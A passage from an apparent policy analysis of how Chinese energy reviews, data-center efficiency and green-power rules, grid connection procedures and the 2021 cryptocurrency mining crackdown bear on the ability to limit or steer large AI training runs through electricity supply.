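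To meet the 80% rule, the 10 MW site would need about 70,000 certificates a year. At an assumed price of 10 yuan each, they would cost 700,000 yuan, which would add about 2% to an electricity bill of about 32 million yuan at the 0.36 yuan per kWh promised in Zhongwei. A company that wanted to train a larger model could buy more certificates.

The rule also had little force when its deadline arrived. The same notice extended green-power shares from aluminum smelting to steel, cement, polysilicon and new data centers in the hubs, but in 2025 officials assessed only the smelters and monitored the rest.

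Order No. 42, which four central bodies issued in June 2026, moves from voluntary incentives to mandatory targets, according to Xiao's *China issues renewables consumption rules set to fuel new growth cycle* (2026). It took effect on 1 August 2026 and provides for monitoring and assessment of key industries. An energy administration official said regulators had not yet decided which industries to include, what targets to set or how to assess them, according to Han's *可再生能源消费新规公布 8月1日起施行* (2026). Officials cited computing's rapid growth as a reason to include it, according to GMT8 Press' *National Energy Administration* (2026). Anyone who falls short must buy certificates to make up the difference, according to Mercom India's *China Sets Renewable Energy Consumption Targets for Industries and Provinces*, so a data center that misses its target would probably face an added expense.

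Existing data centers face lower green-power requirements. Beijing's plan for them set higher 2025 goals for less efficient sites: 20% green power for those with a PUE of 1.2 or less, 30% for those above 1.2 and up to 1.35, and 40% for those above 1.35.

### What inefficient sites pay

Under tiered electricity pricing, a site pays more if it wastes energy. The 2024 plan proposed this for existing data centers below the energy-saving level and new ones below the advanced level, but left the details for further study. The city of Beijing set a surcharge, starting in 2026, for sites whose PUE was above 1.35 the previous year. Its plan covers data centers that use at least 5 million kWh a year.

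The surcharge applies only to the excess electricity. Officials calculate this by subtracting 1.35 from the actual PUE, dividing the result by the actual PUE, and multiplying by the site's total electricity use. The rate is 0.2 yuan per kWh up to a PUE of 1.7 and 0.5 yuan above that. The table applies the formula to the 10 MW site, with electricity at 0.7 yuan per kWh, the middle of the range Dai gives for eastern China.

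| PUE | Excess share of electricity | Surcharge per year | Added to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 or less | none | none | none |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.8 million yuan | 3% |
| 1.7 | 21% | 3.6 million yuan | 6% |
| 1.8 | 25% | 11 million yuan | 18% |

At a PUE of 1.5, the excess electricity costs about 6 million yuan, several times the surcharge. The surcharge becomes serious only above 1.7, where it falls on old and badly run sites. A modern training center at 1.2 pays no surcharge, however large it is. An operator that keeps its PUE below the limit for three months can apply to have the surcharge removed.

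Beijing may have to lower its penalty rates. A June 2026 notice lets regions merge their penalty prices into one and caps the extra charge at 0.1 yuan per kWh, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission and other departments* (2026). It isn't clear whether the cap applies to data centers, or how it would work with a charge on only part of a site's electricity.

### How far data centers comply

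The national PUE target appears to have been within reach. Dai cites an average of 1.42 among data centers in service, a figure from CAICT, the research institute under MIIT. Western sites typically run at 1.15 to 1.25, so only some meet the hub limit of 1.2, though the limit applies to new projects and the range presumably includes older ones. Eastern sites average 1.4 to 1.6. In an Uptime Institute survey, 84% of Chinese data centers less than ten years old ran below 1.5 but only 35% below 1.3. The survey had few responses from China, and managers who responded may run more efficient sites than those who didn't.

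The operator VNET reported an average PUE of 1.24 for 2025, down from 1.27 a year earlier, according to Rallies' *VNET Raises 36% Renewable Energy Use, Launches Hyperscale 2.0*. Renewable sources supplied 36% of its energy, double the previous year's share. The 36% doesn't show that VNET broke the 80% rule, because the rule doesn't apply to all of its sites.

Operators supply nearly all of these numbers, and some have money at stake, since a Beijing site that reports a PUE of 1.34 instead of 1.4 avoids a surcharge. The central government evidently expects some cheating, because the 2024 plan calls for punishing companies that fake their energy savings. Inspectors can check a site's total electricity use against its grid bills, but they depend on the operator's own meters for the share used by IT equipment, which is needed to calculate PUE.

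The evidence on green power is weaker. The computing park at Zhongwei, in the Ningxia hub, used more than 65% green power in 2025, according to a report on the news site Huanqiu. That is below the required 80%, but the park includes older data centers that the rule doesn't cover. Dai puts the average in the western hubs above 80%, but the same article also describes 80% as a target for the clusters there.

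According to a state television report carried by Huanqiu, China Telecom's park in Inner Mongolia runs on 90% green power, saves 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and has a control room that monitors 500,000 servers. These figures are inconsistent. If each kilowatt-hour of green power avoids half a kilogram of carbon dioxide, the saving corresponds to 60 GWh a year. If that were 90% of the park's electricity, each server would draw about 15 watts, which is far too little for a server. The carbon figure may cover a single building or project, or the control room may monitor servers at other sites, but the report doesn't include an explanation.

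## Who controls the grid connection, and can a data center do without it?

A company that has passed its energy review still needs a grid connection, which in most of China comes from the local arm of State Grid or Southern Grid. These utilities must follow the Power Supply Business Rules (供电营业规则), national rules in force since 1 June 2024. The connection limits how much power a site can draw at any moment, unlike the annual figure in a review opinion.

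### Applying for a connection

The data center company applies online or at the grid company's office, with proof of identity, proof of its right to the site, a list of electrical equipment and the project's approval document. The grid company checks how much capacity it has nearby and sends a written supply plan that sets where the site will connect to the grid. It has 10 working days to do this for a site with one supply line and 20 for a site with two. Most large data centers want two in case one fails. If the grid company misses the deadline, it has to explain why. The plan lapses after a year if the data center company hasn't started building its own electrical equipment, though the grid company can extend it once.

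For a supply at 110 kilovolts or more, the company must design that equipment as a substation at the end of the line. The grid company builds whatever the public network needs, inspects the finished site and signs a supply contract that states the site's capacity. Then it installs the meters and switches on the power. State Grid's connection rules follow the same order, with a site survey near the start.

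The paperwork for a grid connection is quick. Guangdong Grid, part of Southern Grid, allows itself a total of 22 working days for a high-voltage user with one line and 32 for a user with two, not counting construction. If the nearest substation has spare capacity, the site may need only a new line and its own transformers. If not, the data center may have to wait three to five years for a new substation. Zhao and colleagues report that in the Gui'an New Area of Guizhou, the local power authorities had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity.

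A grid company has little freedom to turn an applicant away. It may postpone an application if it still lacks capacity after moving other loads around, or if the project is of a kind that the government restricts. The rules set no time limit on a postponement, but they do require grid companies to serve users without discrimination. The Power Supply Supervision Measures, as revised in 2024, also require a grid company to have enough capacity to meet demand in its area. The National Energy Administration enforces these duties and takes complaints. A grid company that kept a data center waiting for years would therefore have to show that it was short of capacity.

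The other ground for postponement depends on government policy restrictions, but the rules don't define which ones count or which level of government can impose them. If a province or the NDRC restricted large AI training sites, the grid company could postpone their applications without any change to the connection rules. Without such a restriction, a grid company has no legal reason to treat a training site differently from any other data center.

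National connection rules don't list a passed energy review among the documents applicants need. The approval document they require shows the government's consent to the investment, and it can be a simple filing. Inner Mongolia's direct-connection rules of January 2026, for example, accept either an approval or a filing. The national rules allow other state policies to add requirements, and the Xinjiang draft described earlier would forbid grid companies to process a connection for a project that hasn't passed its energy review. Elsewhere, a company could apparently get a supply plan while its energy review was still under way, although it couldn't lawfully start construction.

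### What the grid company can do afterwards

Once a site has power, the grid company can act on its own in some cases and needs a government decision in others.

| Action | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | grid company | Power Supply Business Rules, Articles 73–85 |
| Penalty for exceeding contracted capacity | grid company | same rules, Article 101 |
| Paid, voluntary cuts in load | local power authority sets the scheme, users choose to join | Electricity Load Management Measures (2023) |
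| Rationing in a shortage | local government approves the plan, grid company carries it out | same measures, and Article 71 of the business rules |
| Disconnection after a breach | grid company, with notice | business rules, Articles 69–70 |

The grid company buys, installs and seals the billing meters, normally at the boundary between its equipment and the customer's, and can read them remotely. The meters can record the site's highest demand as well as its total use. A data center may install its own meters inside, but the grid company doesn't bill from those.

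Large users in China pay a monthly fee for capacity on top of the price of their electricity. If the 10 MW site secretly installed equipment to draw 40 MW, the grid company could order it to remove the extra equipment and charge it for the extra capacity, plus a penalty of up to three times that charge. If the fee were 30 yuan per kilowatt per month, 30 MW of unauthorized capacity for 100 days would cost about 3 million yuan, and the penalty could add up to 9 million. At 0.36 yuan per kWh, the electricity to run at 40 MW for those 100 days would cost about 35 million. A company in a hurry might accept the fine, but the grid company can also disconnect a site that refuses to remove the equipment. The line and transformers also may not be able to carry four times the load.

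Companies can lawfully keep capacity that they aren't using. A half-empty data center can ask for a temporary reduction in capacity, and the grid company then seals the transformers that the data center doesn't need. The data center can apply to have them unsealed at any time within two years. After that, it has to apply as if for a new connection. A site whose contract already covers 40 MW can raise its load from 10 MW to 40 MW without new consent from the grid company, and the rules on changes of use don't require it to report a switch from inference to training.

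The NDRC's *电力负荷管理办法（2023年版）* (2023) is the main rule for managing load across a whole area. It puts the NDRC in charge nationally and the local government's power authority in charge of each area. Grid companies install the control devices and carry out the measures under that authority's guidance. When supply is tight, the authority pays users who volunteer to use less, a practice called demand response. Under the Yunnan provincial government's *2024年云南省电力需求响应方案* (2024), demand response should be able to cover 5% of the province's highest annual load, with rationing as the fallback.

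Data centers have begun adjusting their power use to suit the grid. Zhao and colleagues report that in December 2025, State Grid's Shanghai branch and China Telecom simulated a local shortage and moved inference tasks running on 104 AI processors to a site in Fujian within three minutes. This cut the load in Shanghai by 50 kilowatts, or 0.5% of the site's 10 MW draw. Guangdong went further in May 2026, when it brought three large telecom data centers into its electricity market through a virtual power plant, a platform that controls many separate loads as one. The centers do more of their non-urgent computing when power is cheap. Operators could pause a training run to reduce load, but moving it to another province would require moving its data and finding an equally large cluster there.

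Rationing, which Chinese officials call orderly power use (有序用电), is mandatory, and local governments list the users subject to it in advance. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市2024年电力负荷管理实施方案* (2024) lists enough users to cover 30% of the city's highest past load, in six levels of 5% each, so a bigger shortage affects more users. In Shanghai, the grid company proposed the load management plan for summer 2025 and the city's economic commission issued the final version. The plan protects households completely and gives priority to strategic emerging industries, a category that normally includes information technology. An AI data center there would probably be among the last to lose power.

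Rationing could interrupt a training run, but it's a poor way to prevent one. Rationing plans are meant for shortages, and once a shortage ends, the grid company has 24 hours to restore supply or explain the delay. A company that regularly saves its model's state would lose some time and then resume from its last save. It would still pay its full capacity charge for the period.

The grid company can disconnect a site for longer only if the customer has committed a breach. Breaches include bills more than 30 days overdue, unauthorized capacity, resale of power and refusal to follow rationing rules. The company must give written notice three to seven days ahead and a second notice 30 minutes before switching off. For customers classed as important, it must also send the written notice to the government's power authority. It can cut power immediately only in an emergency or when it finds theft.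 Exceeding the energy level in a review opinion isn't a listed breach, so an order to close a site for that reason would have to come from the local government.

Under one item on the list, a grid company may cut off a user whose load fluctuates sharply enough to disturb the network, if the user doesn't fix the problem. This could affect AI training more than most other uses of electricity, because the chips in a training run work in step and their demand tends to rise and fall together. The power that AI servers draw can change within a millisecond, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt-scale center's load could swing by 10 MW. But the operator can smooth the load with batteries or software and keep training, so the rule is more an engineering requirement than a limit on the size of the run.

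### Power from a private line or an on-site plant

A company might avoid the grid company by bringing its own power. Since May 2025 it has had a national route for doing so with renewables, called direct green-power connection (绿电直连). The 2025 notice from the NDRC and the National Energy Administration covers wind, solar and biomass plants that supply a single user over a dedicated line.

Most of the notice concerns projects that keep a link to the public grid. The power plant and the user join the grid together at one point, with the plant on the user's side of it. The main conditions are:

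- The user must consume at least 60% of the electricity that the plant could generate in a year.
- The plant must supply at least 30% of the user's total consumption, rising to at least 35% by 2030.
- The project may generally export no more than 20% of the available generation to the public grid, and nothing at all where the local spot market doesn't run continuously.
- Its connection may not exceed 220 kilovolts (330 in some regions), and a project that needs that voltage must first pass a special safety assessment.

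New users can build renewable plants alongside their sites. Existing users can do so only in certain cases, such as to replace power from their own coal or gas plant.

A private line to the 10 MW site would have to supply at least 26 GWh a year, and the other 61 GWh could come from the public grid. To meet the hubs' 80% green-power rule entirely through the line, the company would need 70 GWh a year. Under the 60% condition, it could then build a plant generating up to 117 GWh a year, or about 49 MW of wind turbines running the equivalent of 2,400 full hours. The site would still need almost its full 10 MW from the public grid on a windless night, unless it had batteries or stopped computing.

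The notice sets no minimum or maximum for this backup. The project declares how much grid capacity it wants, the grid company must supply it, and the project must keep its exchange with the grid within that amount. If the project wants more backup than it declared, it has to negotiate the terms and price. If a company declares 3 MW to save money and its own plant then fails, the company is responsible for the outage.

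The grid company also meters and bills the project where it joins the public grid, and the project must have separate approved meters for generation, on-site use and storage. The project pays grid charges under national rules, and provinces can't waive them unlawfully. Grid dispatchers normally have to accept the project's own schedule for generating and using power, but they can override it in an emergency that affects the public system. Dispatchers can also require technical information, because everything inside the project must be open to monitoring and control. So a site with a direct connection buys less electricity from the grid company but may be more visible to it than an ordinary customer.

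A project can also go off-grid. Inner Mongolia requires such a project to be able to run entirely on its own, with no electrical link to the public network, so the grid company can't stop it by refusing a connection or cutting supply. But a training run needs power day and night. On solar alone, the 10 MW site would need 55 to 60 MW of panels to cover an average day, assuming 1,600 full hours of sun a year, and roughly 150 MWh of batteries to get through the night. Getting through three dark days in a row would take about 720 MWh of storage. Adding wind would reduce these requirements considerably, and a company willing to pause the run in bad weather could build less. The company would still need the provincial energy authority to include the plant in its plans, and energy review would still count all the electricity the site used.

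By August 2026, 24 provincial-level regions had issued documents implementing the 2025 notice, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026). In 2026 the NDRC and the energy administration extended direct connection to several users sharing one line, which would suit a park with several data centers. GMT8 Press describes what appear to be the new rules, with the same 60% and 30% conditions.

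The best-known project for computing is in Zhongwei, where the state-owned utility Datang started up a 500 MW solar plant on 2 May 2026 and plans to add 1.5 GW of wind by the end of the year. At 1,600 full-load hours a year for the solar and 2,400 for the wind, the two would average about 500 MW, enough for fifty of the 10 MW sites. Investors believed the solar plant was China's first large direct power supply for computing, and shares of Datang's listed company more than doubled in a month. According to Zhao and colleagues, the company then warned investors that it had only invested in the generation and had no combined computing and power project in operation. So it's hard to tell how much of the output reaches the data centers through a private line.

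In July 2025, the operator Centrin Data opened a data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that combines wind, solar and battery storage with the computing load, a model known as source-grid-load-storage (源网荷储). The site is expected to use 848 GWh of its own green power a year, an average of about 97 MW, but it still relies on the public grid to balance its supply.

On-site fossil-fuel plants are a harder way to avoid depending on the grid. The business rules allow a user to run its own power plant for its own premises, but connecting one without the grid company's consent brings a penalty of 500 yuan per kilowatt, or 5 million yuan for 10 MW. Grid companies also expect data centers to have emergency generators. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kWh, so running the 10 MW site on diesel for a 100-day training run would take about 6 million liters, which would be very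 expensive and hard to hide. Small nuclear plants might one day be a better source, and Zhao and colleagues write that Alibaba and Tencent have invested in companies developing them, but they aren't an option for a company building now.

### Planning computing and power together

In 2026 the central government made the joint planning of computing and electricity (算电协同) national policy. The phrase entered the government's annual work report in March, and an action plan on AI and energy followed on 8 May, with 29 tasks and the aim of a secure, green and affordable energy supply for AI by 2027. Officials are to plan the big renewable bases and the national computing hubs together, gather computing facilities in areas rich in renewable energy, and explore direct supply from nuclear power and hydrogen, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026). Under the plan, how a facility gets its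 power should depend on its size, the local grid's voltage and the local share of renewables.

The energy plan for 2026 to 2030, released in late June, repeats much of this. MLex's *China's five-year energy plan backs AI integration, green power for data centers* (2026) reports that it calls for coordinating renewable bases with computing hubs and promotes direct green-power connections for data centers. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, notes that the previous plan listed data centers as infrastructure to build efficiently and did not mention direct connections, while the new one treats computing as an electricity load to plan for. Ma thinks the government also wants data centers to absorb surplus wind and solar power, partly because China's growing clean-energy exports have caused complaints abroad.

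The 2026 plans give central planners more say over where computing goes by adding energy supply to an existing policy. The 2024 data-center plan had already called for at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity to be in the hub regions by the end of 2025, and for large new sites to go to the hubs first. But in the parts that news reports and analysts describe, the 2026 plans set directions and targets, and no central office allocates power to particular data centers.

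Provinces gain the most control over individual projects. Under the direct-connection notice, the provincial energy authority counts each project's wind and solar capacity in its own plans, sets the export limit, decides how far a plant may be from its user and organizes an outside review. It must consult the grid company but doesn't need its consent. Chongqing's June 2026 plan is one example of how a province uses this role. It calls for direct connections, stricter energy review of new data centers and a cluster of at least ten thousand chips in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 km away, to serve Chongqing users. The plan assigns each task to a city department and none to the grid company.

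The notice takes away some of the grid companies' discretion by barring them from investing in direct-connection projects and requiring them to connect any project that qualifies. State-owned generating companies such as Datang gain a new kind of customer. But a grid company still decides initially whether its substation has room, and a ministry plan can't create more room until someone builds a bigger substation. The provinces would therefore be the most useful partners for anyone hoping to control training through electricity, but they would also have the most to lose because they are competing for the investment.

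### Spare power in the west and the east

Refusing a grid connection matters less where a company can easily find power elsewhere. Nationally, power isn't scarce. In *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng 2026), an official of the China Electricity Council describes the country's reserve capacity as relatively sufficient. State Grid invested about 650 billion yuan in 2025, and its chairman wants investment to run moderately ahead of demand. Gao Xing, an analyst at China Securities, told Zhao and colleagues that AI might add 50 to 100 TWh a year, which is at most about 1% of national consumption.

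The west has more surplus power than the east. Ma finds the biggest clusters of data centers in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions that waste the largest share of their wind and solar power because the grid can't use it all. Shanghai aims to have 500 MW of directly connected generation by 2030, as much as Datang's solar plant in Zhongwei, Ningxia, provides by itself. Eastern cities import much of their power and have less land for wind and solar farms.

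Surplus energy doesn't guarantee a data center a grid connection. Wind and solar farms waste power at midday or on windy nights, but a training site also needs power at other times. The network near a popular cluster can fill up even in a province with plenty of power. Zhao and colleagues report that computing now accounts for 26.2% of the load on Datong's grid and nearly 30% of the electricity used in Zhangjiakou, in northern Hebei. China also plans to raise its cross-country transmission capacity to 420 GW by 2030, according to Zheng. The new lines will send more western power east and narrow the gap between the regions.

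No published figures compare the spare capacity of substations in the eight hubs, so the difference is hard to measure. But the evidence on wasted power and siting makes it fairly clear that a company unable to get power for model training from Shanghai's grid would have a good chance of getting it in Ningxia or Inner Mongolia.

A company could also avoid applying for a grid connection by renting space in a data center that already has one. Zhao and colleagues found that some centers stay at 10% to 20% of capacity for years. A 100 MW site at 20% has room for another 80 MW under its existing contract, if its owner hasn't given the capacity back and its halls can hold AI servers. The grid company would see the load rise but couldn't prevent it by refusing an application.

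## How has China used electricity to stop or to steer computing so far?

In 2021, Chinese governments cut off electricity to cryptocurrency mining sites across the country, mostly on the grounds that mining wasted energy. This is the closest precedent for limiting AI training through electricity.

### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that do nothing but guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first earns new coins. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners in China went where it was cheap, using coal power in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang and hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan. By April 2021, China had about 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining.

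Inner Mongolia acted first against cryptocurrency mining, and did so in stages. Its officials ordered 21 companies to suspend work in 2019, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). In August 2020 the region's industry department told the regional grid company that 21 mining farms should lose their discounted electricity. The owners included Bitmain, then a giant of the mining business, and the state-owned operator China Telecom, according to The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face* (2020). In March 2021 three regional offices ordered every cryptocurrency mine to close by April.

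The closure order was part of a notice about meeting the region's dual-control targets for 2021 to 2025, which included a 14% to 15% cut in energy intensity. Mining was an obvious thing to give up because it used a lot of electricity and added very little to local GDP. At its peak, Bitmain's operation in the city of Ordos ran 25,000 machines. At roughly 1.4 kW each, typical at the time, they would have drawn about 35 MW around the clock.

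Other provinces followed within three months, each through a different office.

| Province, 2021 | Issuing office | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, 9 March | development and reform commission, industry department, energy bureau | close existing mines by April, approve no more |
| Qinghai, 9 June | industry department | close all mining projects |
| Yunnan, 12 June | energy administration | clean up miners' electricity use by the end of June |
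| Sichuan, June | development and reform commission, energy administration | generators to cut power to suspected mines, no new approvals |

Sichuan moved fastest, issuing a notice that told generating companies to cut power immediately to 26 suspected cryptocurrency mining projects. Officials planned to close each project once they had confirmed it was mining. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that miners there lost power early on a Sunday, soon after the notice came out.

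In September the NDRC, the central bank and nine other authorities made the ban national. Power plants could no longer supply a mine from the grid or over a special line, so officials could enforce the ban through the plant even when a mine had a private line. According to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021), this rule was aimed particularly at small hydropower stations. Miners also lost access to the electricity market and faced penalty prices until they closed. The authorities put mining on the list of industries to be eliminated and prohibited anyone from running a mine under the name of a data center.

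The central government also gave local officials a reason to comply. It began judging how well they saved energy partly by whether they kept out new mines, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

### Finding the miners and charging them more

Officials shut the known mines quickly but took longer to find the others. They found some through electricity data. In 2019 police in Zhenjiang, in Jiangsu province, seized nearly 4,000 machines after the power company reported unusual use, but those miners were stealing electricity, which gave the company a financial reason to look. Miners who paid their bills and claimed to run data centers were harder to spot. Bloomberg (2021) reported that some passed themselves off as data researchers or storage facilities. To find them, officials also searched internet traffic, because most miners connect to a mining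 pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and shares out the coins.

By October 2021, officials in Zhejiang and Jiangsu had found hundreds of miners using electricity at public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). In November, the NDRC's spokesperson said the next stage would focus on industrial-scale mining and state-owned entities, Forkast reported.

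Local officials could also hide a cryptocurrency mine. Bloomberg reported that the Communist Party had expelled Xiao Yi, a former Jiangxi official, for offenses that included supporting mining companies and taking bribes. State television later said that one company he had helped used about a tenth of the electricity in Fuzhou, the Jiangxi city where he had been party secretary. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison, finding that he had told city departments to write false reports and reclassify electricity data to conceal the mining. So the electricity data that would reveal an unapproved AI site passes through local offices that may want to keep the site.

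In June 2022 Shanghai tried to hold data center operators responsible for cryptocurrency mining by their customers. Under a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's development and reform commission, every operator had to check its sites for mining, stop any that it or its customers were doing, and sign a pledge by 25 June. The city entered the pledges and operators' compliance in its public credit records. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and credit penalties. Of the measures on record, this comes closest to a rule about what a data center may compute, but it relied on operators' own checks and pledges.

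Penalty electricity prices for cryptocurrency miners varied widely between provinces. Forkast reported that Zhejiang added 0.5 yuan per kWh in early 2022, and that officials in Hangzhou had to explain that this was a punishment, not permission to keep mining. It also reported that Guizhou charged 2 yuan per kWh, backdated to when a mine began operating.

Only Guizhou's price would have stopped an efficient miner. In January 2022 the whole Bitcoin network earned about 900 new coins a day, worth about $36 million at $40,000 each. An efficient machine would have earned about 1.7 yuan for each kilowatt-hour it used. With ordinary power at 0.7 yuan, Zhejiang's surcharge raised the cost to 1.2 yuan, which still left a profit. At Guizhou's price of 2 yuan, the miner would have lost money. Guizhou also backdated the charge, so a miner couldn't profit by mining until caught.

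### How much mining survived

*Bitcoin mining* (2022), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, is the best-known estimate of what happened next. It measures mining by hash rate, the number of guesses per second, in units of a billion billion (EH/s). It estimates each country's share by locating miners from the internet addresses that connect to four partner pools.

On this measure, China's mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.5 EH/s in September, 22.3% of the world total. By January 2022 its share had slipped to 21.1%, but its mining had risen to about 40 EH/s because the global network had grown. Assuming 40 to 60 watts per trillion guesses a second, a fair range for the machines then in use, this mining drew 1.6 to 2.4 GW, equivalent to at least 160 of the 10 MW sites in the earlier sections.

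Neither the reported drop to zero nor the jump that followed is believable. The Cambridge researchers point out that nobody builds that much hidden capacity in a month. They think many miners never stopped, but hid their location behind foreign proxy servers for the first weeks and switched back to local ones when they felt safer. The same map shows Germany and Ireland with 3% and 2% of the world's mining, although the researchers know of no significant mines there.

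The shutdown was real, though. The total hash rate can be estimated from the Bitcoin blockchain without knowing where the miners are. It fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, less than a third of its level that December. Much of the recovery happened abroad. Kazakhstan had 18% of the world total by August 2021, and American mining rose from 26 EH/s in June to 71 EH/s in January 2022.

In late 2025 the mining company Luxor still ranked China third in the world for Bitcoin mining. China's share was 14.05% of a network of more than 1,100 EH/s (Bitcoin News), up slightly from 13.8% the quarter before (TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly*, 2025). That would be about 155 EH/s. Machines that use 20 to 25 watts per trillion guesses a second would draw 3 to 4 GW at that rate, between a sixth and a fifth of the average draw of all China's legal computing centers.

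This estimate is also uncertain. Luxor's public data doesn't break China down by region, and TheEnergyMag relies on people in the equipment trade for its claim that the mines are in Xinjiang. But sales figures give the estimate some support. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the machine maker Canaan earned about 30% of its 2024 revenue in China, up from under 3% in 2022. Even if Luxor's figure is double the true one, well over a gigawatt of banned computing was running four years after the ban. TheEnergyMag attributes this to miners moving off-grid.

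In February 2026, eight central bodies replaced the main 2021 notice on cryptocurrency trading. The new notice still requires officials to find and close existing mines and allow no new ones, according to 廖 and 夏 (2026), in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun.

### Why AI training is a different target

Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently and need only an ordinary internet connection, so a miner can run fifty of them in a shed beside a hydropower station and truck them to Kazakhstan if the police come. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly over fast links, so they normally sit together in a few buildings with heavy cooling and a supply of about 16 MW for every ten thousand H100s. They would be much harder to hide than mining machines, and moving them would require another hall of similar size with power already installed.

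This makes AI training easier to cut off than mining, as long as officials know they want to cut it off. Officials who find a mining machine know what it is for, because it has only one use. AI servers can train models, run them for customers or do scientific work, so officials who find a hall full of them can tell only that someone is using a lot of computing.

The bigger difference between cryptocurrency mining and AI is that Chinese officials saw little value in mining. The September 2021 notice listed mining's low contribution to the economy as a reason for the ban, along with its energy use and emissions. Provinces lost little when they closed the mines, apart from some electricity sales and a few local jobs. By contrast, the government has put AI in its national plans and wants provinces to compete to host it.

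### The power cuts of autumn 2021

Factories lost power in the same months as the cryptocurrency miners. Some cuts were made to meet energy targets and others resulted from a coal shortage, and the two are easy to confuse because they overlapped.

In August 2021 the NDRC published a scorecard for the first half of the year, which showed that energy intensity had risen in nine provinces, including Guangdong, Jiangsu and Yunnan. In the cities where it had risen, the NDRC suspended energy reviews for new energy-intensive projects until the end of the year, except for major projects in national plans. With only a few months to catch up, Yunnan told producers of yellow phosphorus and industrial silicon to limit their average monthly output from September to December to a tenth of August's. The limit was meant to reduce annual energy use, and it applied to whole industries regardless of daily conditions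 on the grid.

Coal had become very expensive, but power plants could sell electricity for at most 10% above a benchmark price, so many were generating at a loss and let their coal stocks run down. In late September, grid operators in the northeast had to cut off homes as well as factories. A province trying to improve its energy score would have had little reason to black out households, so the northeastern cuts look like an emergency measure to keep the grid stable.

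Guangdong had both problems at once, and it's hard to say how much of its factory rationing belongs to each.

On 8 October, about two weeks after the household outages began, the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to stop blanket shutdowns and "campaign-style" carbon cutting. Four days later the NDRC widened the price band for coal power to 20% above or below the benchmark, removed the upper limit for energy-intensive companies, and began moving all industrial and commercial users onto market prices. The change took effect on 15 October, according to Mizuho Bank. Coal mines also raised their output. Fixing the targets took longer: the leadership agreed in December to exempt new renewable power from them, and the notice on how to do it came eleven months later.

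Data centers were not an obvious target for the production cuts or the uncapped prices because, as Fishman notes, they have traditionally been left out of the official group of high energy-consuming industries. Companies in that group had to retrofit or shut down if they couldn't meet efficiency benchmarks. The 2026 inspection list brings data centers closer to that group.

In this episode, provinces were following central targets and had all the power they needed to stop a factory, but Beijing quickly backed down and overruled them when the cuts began to hurt output and households. A province that rationed a prominent AI company's electricity to meet its energy target could expect Beijing to overrule it too, probably sooner.

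### Chips that use too much power

Electricity rules have also affected which chips Chinese companies buy. In March 2025, the Financial Times revealed that the NDRC was advising companies building or expanding data centers to follow an energy-efficiency requirement that Nvidia's H20 chip did not meet. According to the report, officials had not strictly enforced the requirement.

The H20 fell short of China's energy-saving level because Nvidia had cut its speed much more than its power use. American rules limited the speed of exported chips but not their electricity use. The H20's rated speed is about 15% of the H100's, but its power limit is 400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. That gives it about 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 for the H100. In August 2025 a social media account linked to Chinese state television gave the official energy-saving level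 as 0.5 and said the H20 was neither green, nor advanced, nor safe. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has more than twice the H20's rated speed at similar power, would meet that level.

The chip efficiency rule is only partly confirmed. The 2024 action plan has efficiency rules for servers, but it gives no figure for AI chips and doesn't mention any manufacturer. The chip requirement comes from press reports and the state television account, which at least agree with each other and with the H20's published specifications.

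Nobody can say whether the efficiency rule would have driven the H20 out of the Chinese market, because other decisions intervened. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a license for H20 exports, which stopped sales for months. After the United States relented in July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it, which was a more direct method than efficiency standards. Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy* describes Chinese technology companies as effectively blocked from using Nvidia's chips.

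### Discounts for domestic chips

The switch to domestic chips raised electricity bills, and companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent complained. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering large electricity discounts to data centers that used Chinese chips. According to a summary of the report in Tom's Hardware, the discounts cut some bills by up to 50%, and data centers that use foreign chips don't qualify. The summary includes no rate schedule or government document, so the size of a typical discount is unclear. It also attributes the money to the third phase of China's national chip investment fund, which seems doubtful because that fund exists to buy stakes in chip companies.

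According to the Financial Times, Chinese chips used 30% to 50% more electricity than the H20 to produce the same amount of AI output. Under the official measure, however, the H20 was the inefficient chip. Both can be true, because the H20 has fast memory for its modest rated speed, and fast memory matters a lot in inference. A rule based on rated speed could therefore push companies toward chips that use more power for the same work. Officials would surely have noticed this if saving energy had been their main purpose.

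A company that needs 40% more electricity but gets it at half the price pays 70% of what it paid before. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing once the chips are counted. A server with eight H100-class chips uses about 110,000 kWh a year, including cooling, which costs 44,000 yuan at 0.4 yuan per kWh. A 50% discount saves 22,000 yuan a year, about 1% of the price of a server that costs perhaps 2 million yuan. I would not expect that alone to change which chips a company buys. The discounts look more like compensation for a choice that Beijing had already made for these companies.

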